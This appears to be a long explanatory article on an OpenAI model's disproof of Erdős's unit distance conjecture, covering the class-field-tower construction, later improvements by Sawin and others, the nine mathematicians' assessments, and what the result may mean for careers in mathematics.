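Alon and colleagues let six primes ramify: 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. The square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 generate the starting field, so d is 5. (Using √21 and √33 instead of √3, √7 and √11 keeps the prime 2 from ramifying at this stage.) They choose 101 as the prime that must split. The tower has at most five relations, and splitting 101 adds one, for a total of at most six. That is just below the limit of 5²/4 = 6.25, so the tower is infinite. With only five ramified primes, there would be five relations and a limit of 4, and the theorem would be inconclusive.

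After adding i, none of the fields has a root discriminant above

r = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 = 510,510.

The class number is then at most r^(2f), and the lemma on ideals gives at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f numbers of size 1. So u = (k + 1)/r², and v is r/2. The condition u > 36v/π becomes k + 1 > 18r³/π, where the right-hand side is about 7.6 × 10¹⁷. The nine mathematicians choose the smallest k that satisfies this.

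Such a large k is expensive. The numbers of size 1 are fractions with denominators as large as 101^(2k), so the lattice has to be extremely fine, with δ about 101^(−2k). Putting everything into the two bounds gives the exponent

1 + log(uπ/36v) / log(36/δ²) ≈ 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸.

The denominator of that fraction is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹. The numerator is only about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹, and it is positive only because 18r³/π is not a whole number and k + 1 has to be rounded up. The size of the famous 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ is therefore largely a result of rounding. Making k about 2.7 times larger in the same formula raises the surplus to about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰, some 10¹⁷ times larger. The nine mathematicians had no reason to make this change, since any positive surplus was enough for the theorem.

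### Why such a small surplus is enough

Both forms of Erdős's conjecture rule out any fixed surplus, however small. The stronger form allows a surplus of C/log log n, which falls below 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ once n is large enough, whatever the constant C. The tower provides point sets beyond that size.

The formula guarantees more pairs than points only once n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, though a simple line of evenly spaced points already has almost as many pairs as points. The guarantee overtakes Erdős's grid only when log log n passes about 10³⁷. Nobody could draw these sets or search for them with a computer, and at any practical size the grid is better than what this formula guarantees.

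The same point sets refute a related conjecture from 1997, according to *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*. The conjecture predicted that the points in a set could not all have many neighbours at a single distance, even if that distance could differ from point to point. In the new sets, the average number of neighbours at distance one is a fixed power of n. Removing the points with few such neighbours leaves a set in which every point has many.

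### What people changed

The model's own version is harder than the companion paper's. It uses each prime ideal only once (k = 1), so each pair gives only two choices, and it needs many split primes, instead of one large power, to exceed the class number. Enough split primes are available because the number of relations a tower allows grows with the square of the number of ramified primes, while the logarithm of the class number, per unit of degree, grows only slightly faster than the number of ramified primes. With enough ramified primes, the total number of choices therefore exceeds the class number.

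After reading the proof, Sawin noticed that a single split prime with a high power would be enough. The model had also built its tower from fields whose degrees were multiples of 3. According to its answer, this avoided complications with the prime 2. Victor Wang suggested using powers of 2 instead, which was simpler to write down. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect.

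Sawin's own paper then proved a better exponent, 1.014114. Much of the improvement comes from requiring the primes that supply factors to split only at the last step, when i is added to the field. In the worked example, 101 has to split at every level of the tower, and primes that do this are usually large. The weaker requirement allows 2, 3, 5 and other small primes, which add choices with a far smaller penalty. The final construction uses 13 ramified primes, from 3 to 43, and 22 primes to supply factors, from 2 to 179. The powers run from 50 for the prime 2 down to 6 for the largest. This time the count for the infinite tower exactly equals the limit, 36 = 12²/4.

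Sawin also used Stéphane Louboutin's sharper estimate of the class number, and replaced the class number of K with a smaller quantity, its ratio to the class number of L. Together these changes raise the fraction in the exponent from 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ over 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to 3.88 over 275.

Sawin remarked that none of these choices were "optimized very carefully", and others began improving them at once. According to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, on 21 May the user mlewko posted a set of 74 ramified primes and 1,082 others, found with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, that raised the exponent to 1.0318. Within days Naslund, also using ChatGPT, reached 1.03583 by changing parts of the argument as well as the numbers. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) presents open-source software that reproduces Sawin's parameters and then searches for better ones. By July, Tao listed 0.03583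 on his blog, What's new, as the known surplus over 1, although the table still marks it as unverified.

Better parameters alone can improve the result only up to a point. Sawin's ceiling of about 1.243 assumes that the classes of ideals cause no loss, so the method's real limit may well be lower.

### The proofs from Claude Mythos

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic employees reported that their model Claude Mythos could also refute the conjecture. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, separate copies of the model worked on the problem, one copy summarised their ideas, and further copies started from the summary. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, though it reportedly found OpenAI's solution too. Daniel Litt judged the alternative result "a bit worse".

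Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, wrote up one such proof, which Anthropic published as *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*. The proof gets its steps of length 1 from units, the whole numbers of a field whose reciprocals are also whole numbers of that field. The Gaussian integers have only four units, the quarter turns of the grid. Larger fields can have infinitely many. For example, 9 − 4√5 is a unit because multiplying it by 9 + 4√5 gives 1, and all its powers are units too. In fields with a suitable mixture of real and complex coordinates, units produce infinitely many solutions of a² + b² = 4 in whole numbers of the field. Halving a and b gives a step of length 1.

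These steps have length 1 in the plane but can be large in the other coordinates, so the window has to grow with the degree. The number of points then grows faster than exponentially, and the surplus in the exponent slowly shrinks toward zero. The surplus is still large enough to refute the stronger form of Erdős's conjecture, but not the weaker one.

Tao's blog *What's new* gives a different construction that also came out of work with Mythos. It uses simple fields made by adding i and many square roots of primes, and doesn't need Golod and Shafarevich's result. The root discriminant grows, but slowly enough for the construction to work if the number of split primes grows with the degree. This construction also refutes only the stronger form, but gives a better bound than Anthropic's paper. In the table, c is a positive constant that differs from row to row.

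| Construction | What grows | Surplus in the exponent | Form of the conjecture refuted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős's grid | Number of primes | c/log log n | Neither |
| Anthropic's published proof | Degree and size of window | c log log log n/log log n | Stronger only |
| Square-root fields, in Tao's account | Degree and number of primes | c/log log log n | Stronger only |
| OpenAI's proof | Degree | Fixed | Both |

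Putting the Golod–Shafarevich towers back into the square-root construction recovers OpenAI's full theorem. Tao can easily imagine people or machines finding the square-root version first, as a fairly natural extension of the grid, and only later seeing what the towers would add.

An AI system later reached the towers without access to OpenAI's paper. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), published in September, a team ran many agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access. The system carried partial results and failed attempts forward from round to round. After 15 rounds, it produced a 22-page draft that had the same central design and aimed for an explicit exponent above 1.

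## How did the first mathematicians to read the proof judge it?

None of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper doubted the proof, and most admired it. They differed on how original it was and on what it showed about AI. One was relieved that the model had disproved Erdős's conjecture, because a proof would have worried him much more.

### Why OpenAI wanted outside readers

In October 2025, OpenAI had celebrated a breakthrough on the Erdős problems that turned out to be a literature search. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Mark Sellke, who later helped verify the unit distance proof, posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, then a vice president of the company, restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and said they had all been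 open for decades. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim.

GPT-5 had in fact found papers in which other people had already solved the ten problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed them, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. Weil's post has since disappeared. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called it an embarrassing blunder.

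Hobbyists made the same mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved entirely on its own. A few hours later another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper, Quanta Magazine reports.

In May 2026 OpenAI consulted mathematicians, including Bloom, before it announced anything. The embarrassment of the October episode may have been the reason, but this is a guess, because the announcement does not mention that episode. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* noted that the company seemed more careful this time. The proof needed specialist readers in any case, because it applied class field towers to a geometry problem.

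The mathematicians had to work quickly. Will Sawin remembers OpenAI's email arriving on a Friday night or Saturday morning and taking up his whole weekend, according to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*. The companion paper cites a web page accessed on Saturday 9 May, so the group seems to have had about eleven days before the announcement.

### An important result, but not the one they had hoped for

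In the reflections he and his colleagues attached to their proof, Noga Alon emphasized the problem's importance most. He had heard Erdős mention it in several lectures, and he believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry has thought about it. He called the solution "an outstanding achievement". Timothy Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, he would have recommended it "without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. Daniel Litt considered it the first result an AI had produced on its own that was exciting in itself, not just as a sign of things to come.

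Some mathematicians praised the argument more than the result. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never heard of the problem before they heard of the solution, so they were better placed to judge the proof than the problem. Shankar called the proof a clean execution of a very beautiful idea, and Wood called it a beautiful application of number theory. Gowers knew the problem but admitted that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail.

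Bloom wrote that a proof of the conjecture would have been "truly incredible", but his surprise lessened when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and again when he saw that it was, with hindsight, a natural extension of Erdős's grid. He gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better. They have learned that deep number theory has much more to offer the subject than they suspected, but the counterexample provides none of the powerful geometric tools that a proof would probably have required. Bloom expected some people in the area to be a little disappointed.

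Gowers first heard about the result on a Zoom call with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, and mistakenly thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening getting used to the idea that it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". It was "a big relief" to learn of his mistake from an email the next morning.

Gowers was comparing the unit distance problem with the distinct distances problem, which asks how few different distances n points can have. In 2011 Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely solved the distinct distances problem, using unexpected tools that led to solutions of many other problems. Even those tools did not solve the unit distance problem, so Gowers assumed that proving the conjecture would take another major new idea, and an AI with major new ideas would have disturbed him. He found a counterexample less threatening because he could imagine a computer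 finding one by trying lots of things and getting lucky, though he did not claim that this is what happened. Sawin told Gizmodo that a disproof is easier because it needs only one well-chosen sequence of arrangements of points, while an upper bound has to hold for every possible arrangement.

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, a group that included Bloom and Sawin applied techniques related to the construction to another famous question, Erdős's sum-product conjecture. It says that no large set of numbers can have both few different sums and few different products when its members are combined in pairs. The numbers from 1 to 10, for example, have only 19 different sums but 42 products, while the first ten powers of 2 have 55 sums and 19 products. The group found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than the conjecture allows. The version for whole numbers was still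 open when Quanta Magazine wrote about it in August.

Sawin was less hopeful about two more closely related problems. In the companion paper, he found serious obstacles to extending the method to distinct distances and to unit distances in three-dimensional space. In the original problem, each suitable prime at least doubles the number of choices. For distinct distances, a prime near 100 would reduce the number of distances by only about 1%, far too little to offset the method's losses elsewhere.

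### Why a machine got there first

Bloom thinks people missed the counterexample because four unlikely things had to coincide. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the conjecture, seriously try to disprove it, persist in looking at other number fields, and know enough class field theory to see that existing results would complete the disproof. The model met all four conditions.

Mathematicians missed the disproof largely because they commonly believed Erdős was right. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but he never considered trying to disprove the conjecture, because its connection with distinct distances had persuaded him it was true. If no distance can occur much more than n times among n points, then the roughly n²/2 pairs of points must involve not much fewer than n different distances. So the unit distance conjecture implies the distinct distances conjecture,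 which Guth and Katz had already proved. Gowers took this as a sign that someone would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture too, but a false statement can have true consequences.

Even Erdős was unsure at first, Sawin told Gizmodo, and grew more confident as the decades passed without a better construction. (Bloom thinks he believed it all along.)

The proof's tools also came from number theory, outside the fields usually associated with the problem. Victor Wang had learned about the unit distance problem more than ten years earlier, from lectures that concentrated on its geometric and combinatorial side, and only began to appreciate the role of number theory after the proof appeared. Litt concluded that mathematicians have good reasons to specialise, but that if nobody working on a problem knows the tools that solve it, specialisation has "cost us some high-quality science".

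Neither explanation fits Tsimerman, who knew the number theory and had looked for a counterexample made from number fields at the suggestion of the mathematician Boris Alexeev. He considered letting the degree of the fields grow, but kept it bounded. He found the idea of letting it grow "very scary" because it is hard to keep any intuition about what is happening, and the attempt often takes a lot of time and then fails. He would also have had to decide how large to make the primes and the window, and how much splitting to require. He gave up after working on the problem only briefly.

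Sawin explained why such a search gives so little encouragement. The most natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to replace the Gaussian integers with the whole numbers of some larger field, keep that field fixed, and take more and more points. Every choice of field gives essentially Erdős's bound again, so someone who tried a few would see no improvement and have no reason to try an infinite sequence of them.

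This makes patience the most convincing explanation, at least for the people who came closest. Tsimerman suggested that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without being overwhelmed, though he added that this was not yet robustly true. Gowers noted that a model needs to manage its time much less than mathematicians do, so it can try hard to prove things that seem unlikely. Bloom wrote of superhuman patience combined with familiarity with a vast range of technical tools.

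Shankar found support for this in the model's recorded reasoning. The prompt did not favour either answer, but most of the reasoning went into trying to build a counterexample. Shankar took this as a sign of some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a preference for constructions. However, outsiders had only an edited version of the reasoning, which weakens this evidence. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* describes itself as a summary, and whoever shortened the hundreds of pages may have kept more of the successful approach than of the failures.

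Wood doubted that the model had done anything beyond human ability. She believes that if the same experts had spent as much time looking for a counterexample as they did reading the AI's, they would have found one. But she added that without the AI's claim, nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble such a group, and its members might not have agreed to work on the problem. Nobody can test her belief on these nine experts now that they know the answer. In her scenario, the group would also have had the advantage of knowing to look for a counterexample rather than a proof.

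### Was the idea original?

Gowers tried to work out how much such information is worth. His research group at Cambridge has discussed a measure of difficulty that he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". (The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of its shortest complete description.) The measure uses an imaginary book that translates strings of 0s and 1s into hints, with the shortest strings reserved for the most generally useful hints. The difficulty of a proof is then roughly the length of the shortest string that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert without the hints could still try all 2^k strings of length k, so Gowers suggests something like 2^k + t as the measure, where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof.

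His first hint for the unit distance proof is to look for a counterexample, and his second is to generalise the best known construction. Sawin added a third, which is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the size of the primes bounded. An expert might need more help after that.

The first hint can be written as one digit, say 0 for a disproof and 1 for a proof, but it gives more than one digit's worth of information because it is surprising. Someone who had given the conjecture a 1 in 16 chance of being false would learn as much from it as from the results of four coin tosses, since log₂ 16 = 4. Even so, Gowers suspects that the full list of hints would be fairly short, and that the list an expert would have needed to reach Guth and Katz's proof would be quite a bit longer. He admits that he is "speculating wildly" and gives no figure for either proof.

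Shankar praised the proof's originality the most, crediting AI models with ingenious ideas of their own. Shankar wrote that fixing the primes and varying the field is familiar in some parts of number theory, but that letting the degree grow is much less common in a problem set in a space of fixed dimension, such as the plane. Yet Shankar also considered the proof very "human".

Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, claimed less for the model than Shankar did. He told Scientific American that it had not invented something fundamentally new that nobody expected, but had "just executed like an amazing mathematician". In *How AI solved an open math problem*, Hulick quotes him as saying that the proof "isn't exactly the spark of genius" that mathematicians sometimes see. He thinks the model is very good at combining existing things.

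Commentators outside the nine mostly agreed with Bubeck. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, found the result impressive but saw no genuinely new techniques and no radical break from AI’s earlier progress in mathematics. Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, divides research into expertise, sustained effort and occasional conceptual leaps. She thinks the first two explain this success, and in June she thought it unclear whether AI could make the leaps.

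Sawin and Gowers seem to contradict each other on how the proof compares with earlier AI proofs because they used different standards. Gowers was judging whether the paper belonged in a top journal, for which the fame of the problem matters a great deal, and he wrote that no previous AI-generated proof had come close to it. Sawin told Gizmodo that this proof was not much cleverer than the most impressive AI results he had seen before, though the idea was more intricate and the problem much better known.

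The mathematicians roughly agree that the components were old and that nobody had put them together in this way before. Whether to call that original is partly a choice of words, and Tsimerman warned that people always want to call a proof obvious once they have seen it. Litt compared the solution with Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Both solved well-known problems with fairly short, clever arguments, and mathematicians give Dvir and Huang full credit for them. Devlin said more bluntly that a graduate student who had found this counterexample would now be a celebrity.

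### What they concluded about AI

Alon had tried ChatGPT only briefly before May, but the proof convinced him that it is hard to overestimate how much AI could change mathematical research. He has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, but by August he had stopped trying to solve more. He told Quanta Magazine that "there is no point anymore" now that AI has started to solve them.

Gowers bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected. He considered a more reassuring view, that AI merely has an advantage with certain styles of problem and is not about to overtake mathematicians, but he did not expect that view to last. He doubted that anyone could show that people can do something in mathematics that AI cannot do at all, and thought it might be possible to show only that people do some things more efficiently.

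Litt was more interested in how many famous problems have short solutions that people have overlooked. Human mathematicians pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI work had come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. That approach works well if there are many such overlooked solutions. Litt told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding one, but guessed that they would turn out not to be so rare.

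By contrast, Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist outside the group, described two possible futures in *Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity from 24 May 2026. In one, the result was a "perfect storm" that might not recur for a while, because the problem was interesting, the necessary mathematics already existed, and the answer was a counterexample. In the other, mathematicians would ask AI for help so readily that they would lose the ability, or at least the patience, to find proofs themselves.

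OpenAI ruled out the first future less than seven weeks later, on 10 July, when it released the AI proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which was not a counterexample. The result fits Litt's guess very well but gives less support to Gowers's bet, since mathematicians could still say that the problem had been easier than its reputation.

The other reflections were more cautious about drawing conclusions. Wood pointed out that one success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Bloom stressed that people had significantly improved the original argument and would still have to explore its consequences. Sawin wrote only about the mathematics. He told Gizmodo that he currently regards AI as a tool that is useful for searching the literature and proofreading papers, but not very effective at generating ideas in his own work. Wang declined to comment on the future of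 AI and instead wrote about what mathematicians and AI companies owe each other.

### How far the nine speak for mathematicians

OpenAI chose the nine readers without aiming for a representative sample of mathematicians. Most work in number theory, which made them good judges of the proof but perhaps also more likely to enjoy it than the discrete geometers whom Bloom expected to be disappointed. All of them have successful careers. This selection matters more for their judgements of beauty, importance and the future of AI than for whether the proof is correct. It casts no doubt on correctness, because a real error found by one competent reader would have outweighed any amount of praise from the others.

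There is no sign that OpenAI shaped what the mathematicians wrote. Scientific American reports that the company solicited the comments but had no direct involvement in writing them. The authors declare funding from public research bodies, universities and foundations, but none from OpenAI. Tsimerman announced in July that he was joining the company, but nothing suggests that he was already planning to when he wrote his reflection in May. The paper also includes criticism, such as Wood's complaint that the AI's proof failed to cite closely related work.

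OpenAI chose which of the mathematicians' comments to repeat in its announcement. The main text quotes Gowers calling the result a milestone, but leaves out his relief that it was only a disproof. It quotes Shankar on original ideas, and Bloom's "moderated yes" and his hopeful closing lines about unseen wonders. It omits the paragraph between them, in which Bloom explains why some in the area might be disappointed. Readers who saw only the announcement would have thought the nine mathematicians were more uniformly enthusiastic than they were.

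Sceptics outside the group mostly accepted the mathematics but questioned how OpenAI had described it. Gasarch reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, argued that the proof was AI-assisted, not AI-generated. Gasarch thought there might be a continuum between the two, but settled on "AI-generated" because he trusts Alon and the other authors. Much of the favourable opinion elsewhere also relies on these nine authors, so the articles expressing it are largely not separate endorsements. Lee's article relies on Gowers to judge the proof's quality, and Smithsonian magazine relies on Litt, Alon, Bloom and Sawin.

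Rodrigo Ochigame, the Leiden historian, objected that OpenAI had kept secret basic information needed to assess the result's scientific meaning, including the prompts, the training data and the computing power. He was too harsh about the prompts, since the proof paper prints the one the model received. Sawin shared the complaint about computing power. He told Gizmodo that he did not know how much OpenAI had used or how many other problems it had tried, so he could not tell how hard the proof had been for the model to find. Sawin thought the truth lay "somewhere in between" the end of human mathematics and nothing at all, but he was not sure where.

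## Will there still be careers in mathematics?

Nobody knows yet. In a survey that closed in October 2026, most of the graduate students and postdocs who replied said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Their answers are strong evidence of alarm, but they don't show that any jobs have been lost.

One worry is that universities might hire fewer mathematicians if administrators believe AI can replace them, and that governments might cut research grants for the same reason. Another is that students might lose the manageable problems on which they learn to do research. The work that remains also might not appeal to the people who now go into mathematics because they love it.

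### Two Fields medallists, two forecasts

At the prize winners' press conference in Philadelphia on 23 July, a high school reporter asked each panellist what they would tell students who feared that AI would leave less room for them in mathematics. According to Understanding AI, Jacob Tsimerman advised students to keep learning and engage with AI, but he also thought they were right to pay attention. "I don't think it'll exist the way it exists right now," he said of the profession. The next day he said he was quite confident that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do".

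Yu Deng of the University of Chicago was "on the more optimistic side". Deng expects people to supply new theories, ideas and frameworks while AI handles some of the technical details. As AI gets stronger, Deng said, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Deng expects the way people study mathematics to change, but not the joy they get from it.

Both men expect the present job to change. Tsimerman's forecast covers only what mathematicians "currently do", so it doesn't rule out their doing other work. The two differ over whether that work will amount to a profession. Deng's forecast is hard to test, because mathematicians can always decide afterwards that whatever AI has learned to do was a technical detail. If AI ended up doing everything except choosing the questions, Deng could still claim to have been right, even though universities might need far fewer mathematicians.

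Tsimerman's new employer, OpenAI, benefits when people believe its models will soon be superhuman, but he presented the forecast as a reason for alarm. In early August he helped organise a day-long meeting at OpenAI's offices, where about 40 people discussed what to do once AI surpasses them, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026). In a talk there called "The End of Mathematics", Daniel Litt described a worst case in which AI produces so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts. He considers this unlikely but thinks mathematicians urgently need to adapt.

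Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described some gentler possibilities. Mathematics might become like software engineering, with AI helping hundreds of people work on one problem, or like physics, with AI models serving as the particle accelerators. It might also become like museum curation, with people choosing among AI's discoveries. The number of jobs would vary greatly between these futures, since a large software project needs hundreds of engineers and a museum needs only a few curators.

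### Have mathematicians always moved on?

Many of the mathematicians in Philadelphia agreed with Deng, and the history of computing supports their view. Jordan Ellenberg argued in 2014 that mathematicians move on to something harder whenever computers take over part of their work, and this has held so far. He expected that if machines took over much of today's research too, mathematicians would reclassify it as "computation". He made an exception for machines that completely surpass human minds and end civilisation.

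Nobody disputes that there will always be harder mathematics to do, but the argument also requires that people stay better at it than machines for long enough to build careers. This was easy with older software, because a program that multiplies large numbers can't do anything else. But a general-purpose model's successor may also be better than mathematicians at whatever they have moved on to.

Leading models struggled with arithmetic three years before the congress, and many doctorates take longer than that, so a student could choose a topic that seems safe from AI and find by graduation that it isn't. Reclassifying research as computation would protect the definition of mathematics, but it would not protect the jobs of people whom universities pay to do that research.

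Tsimerman answered that people had said AI could speak but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest problems but would never do research. He expects AI to pass the next supposed limit as well. Those failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain about what AI will never do, but they don't prove that there is no limit. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks that models could hit a ceiling or go on to produce genuinely novel mathematics, and that the evidence so far fits either outcome.

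Burnham's complaint that mathematicians judge AI by its present ability and ignore the trend is easier to check, because many of them spoke to reporters in 2026. In March, Litt said in the Science Friday radio segment *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026) that AI had definitely not revolutionised mathematics yet. He knew of perhaps three Erdős problems that AI had solved on its own. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that none of the people interviewed thought AI would replace mathematicians.

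The day after OpenAI's announcement, Castelvecchi's *Nature* feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (21 May 2026) reported a consensus that people would stay in control "for a while at least". In it, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind hoped that AI and mathematicians might jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030. Less than five months later, Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a human would have instantly won the medal for a new AI proof. The New York Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with that remark.

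Some of these statements were accurate at the time. Litt was describing the present, and he told Castelvecchi that the sceptics were wrong about AI's potential. But a student choosing a career needs to know about the next ten years, and descriptions of the present went out of date within months. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told Castelvecchi that he didn't "even dare to think" what the next five years would bring.

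### Is theory-building safe?

The limit of AI that mathematicians now mention most often is theory-building, which means inventing new definitions and frameworks rather than solving problems already stated. One example is the invention of ideals, which the unit distance proof relies on. Several people in Philadelphia doubted that AI would be good at this.

In March, Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University said on Science Friday that there were no examples of AI coming up with problem statements or "new mathematical universes to explore". Litt added that the most influential mathematics is often a new way of thinking that one person spreads to a community, and that it is closer to philosophy than to science. In June, Terence Tao compared human experts to mountain climbers who patiently scout out the terrain, in an interview with Johnson.

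The best evidence for this division of labour came in August from one of OpenAI's ten new results, an infinite group (a kind of algebraic structure) that no finite structure can approximate. OpenAI's model had bridged a gap between two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, from 2016 and 2019. Kun and Thom quickly wrote a follow-up that simplified the result and built on it. Thom told The Washington Post that the model had solved the problem very cleverly, but that the new concepts emerged when people engaged with the proof. "So it's not yet the AI that does it," he said.

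This is very close to what Deng predicted, but the "yet" was soon challenged. In September, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that work by Anthropic's Claude showed AI could do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it" (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026). Such research falls short of inventing a theory, but it suggests that AI may progress gradually from solving problems to building theories, without a separate breakthrough.

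AI could also damage theory-building even if it never builds theories itself. Mathematicians often show the value of a new theory by using it to solve an old problem, and the hope of solving that problem keeps them working through years of intermediate steps. One early-career mathematician who answered the October survey found it harder to justify those steps once AI has "bashed out" the problem at the end. If AI solves the problems by other means, theory-builders will need another way to show colleagues, journals and funders that their theories are worth having.

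### How would students learn?

Theory-builders usually start out by solving problems. An adviser gives a new graduate student a question that is open but manageable. The student gets stuck, learns the techniques needed to make progress and, with luck, publishes a first paper. But AI is now good at this kind of problem. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT estimate that a language model can produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Their *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) takes this as the starting point for redesigning the profession.

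Such problems can still be good practice, since students have always done exercises whose answers their teachers knew. One survey respondent got a first paper because an older graduate student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could easily do them now, but they gave the respondent a project, a lot of new knowledge and a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. The respondent wants advisers to keep giving students such projects even if ChatGPT could do them.

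But students also need publications. One respondent avoids AI, believing that relying on it at this stage would weaken their ability to solve problems, but sees classmates who use it publish more. Another's adviser expects heavy use of AI, which leaves less room to learn things slowly. A third has already decided against at least two projects because of the risk of spending two months on a well-known conjecture that AI then solves in one attempt.

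Several respondents thought that AI was already harming their abilities. One sometimes asks it to explain an argument step by step instead of working it out, and finds the work harder with each later attempt: "I genuinely feel this is making me stupider". This fits what Riehl said in March, that mathematicians improve by trying to solve a problem and failing in a way that builds intuition for the next similar one. A student who gets the answer within an hour doesn't build that intuition.

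Other students had better experiences. One gets stuck much less often because AI always has another suggestion, but has missed obvious ideas that it didn't suggest. Another no longer has to wait to meet with an adviser to clear up a question about a paper. This helps because advisers are busy, but students can't easily tell whether they are learning more or just finishing sooner.

In a short version of their essay *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), written for the website Proofs and Prompts, Etingof and Gerovitch propose that a doctoral thesis need not contain the first proof of a result. Its originality could lie in its questions, methods or connections instead. Students would still solve problems as training, and oral examinations would help to test their understanding.

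They also propose small research groups led by a faculty member. Each group would first discuss a problem while the students take notes. The leader would then ask AI to respond to the notes, and the students would divide up the answer, check it and discuss it. Many respondents value this order, in which people think about a problem before using AI. But the groups would help a student's career only if other universities hired on the same basis.

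In October, a group of researchers in symplectic geometry published guidelines, Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026). The researchers consider doctoral students the people most affected by AI in mathematics, professionally and psychologically, and admit that their guidelines "may soon be obsolete".

### What early-career mathematicians expect

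The mathematicians at the congress in July mostly used AI for small parts of their work, and Jeremy Avigad thought those early in their careers were the most anxious about it. Three mathematicians at MIT tested his impression on a larger group that autumn. They surveyed graduate students and postdocs because they felt that Fields medallists and famous professors had dominated the discussion "from the safety of a secure job". *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports 268 responses, received between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% came from graduate students and the rest from postdocs, at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States.

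Of the 266 people who answered the question, 69.9% said their probability of continuing in academic mathematics had fallen over the last couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, took further percentages from the survey's charts. In the table, a tenure-track job is one that can lead to a permanent professorship.

| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
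| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Romero overstates this in calling it "what a dying field looks like". The question measured the direction of change but not its size, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. Brandenberger and colleagues also warn that the survey was informal. It spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. Even so, negative answers outnumber positive ones by more than seven to one on three of the four questions, and only a very skewed sample would produce that from a contented population.

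These answers are much gloomier than the interviews in Philadelphia. Part of the reason must be that the respondents were younger and less secure, but OpenAI had also announced another major result. On 8 September, nine days before the survey opened, it announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Each Millennium problem carries a prize of a million dollars. Almost everyone answered the survey before OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October, so a later survey might have been gloomier still.

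Two days after the September announcement, Ken Ono spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Ono, who had been depressed about AI in 2025, now works for the start-up Axiom Math. He told the students that the profession they were graduating into "might not even exist". They responded angrily and asked so many questions that he couldn't get through a single slide uninterrupted, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

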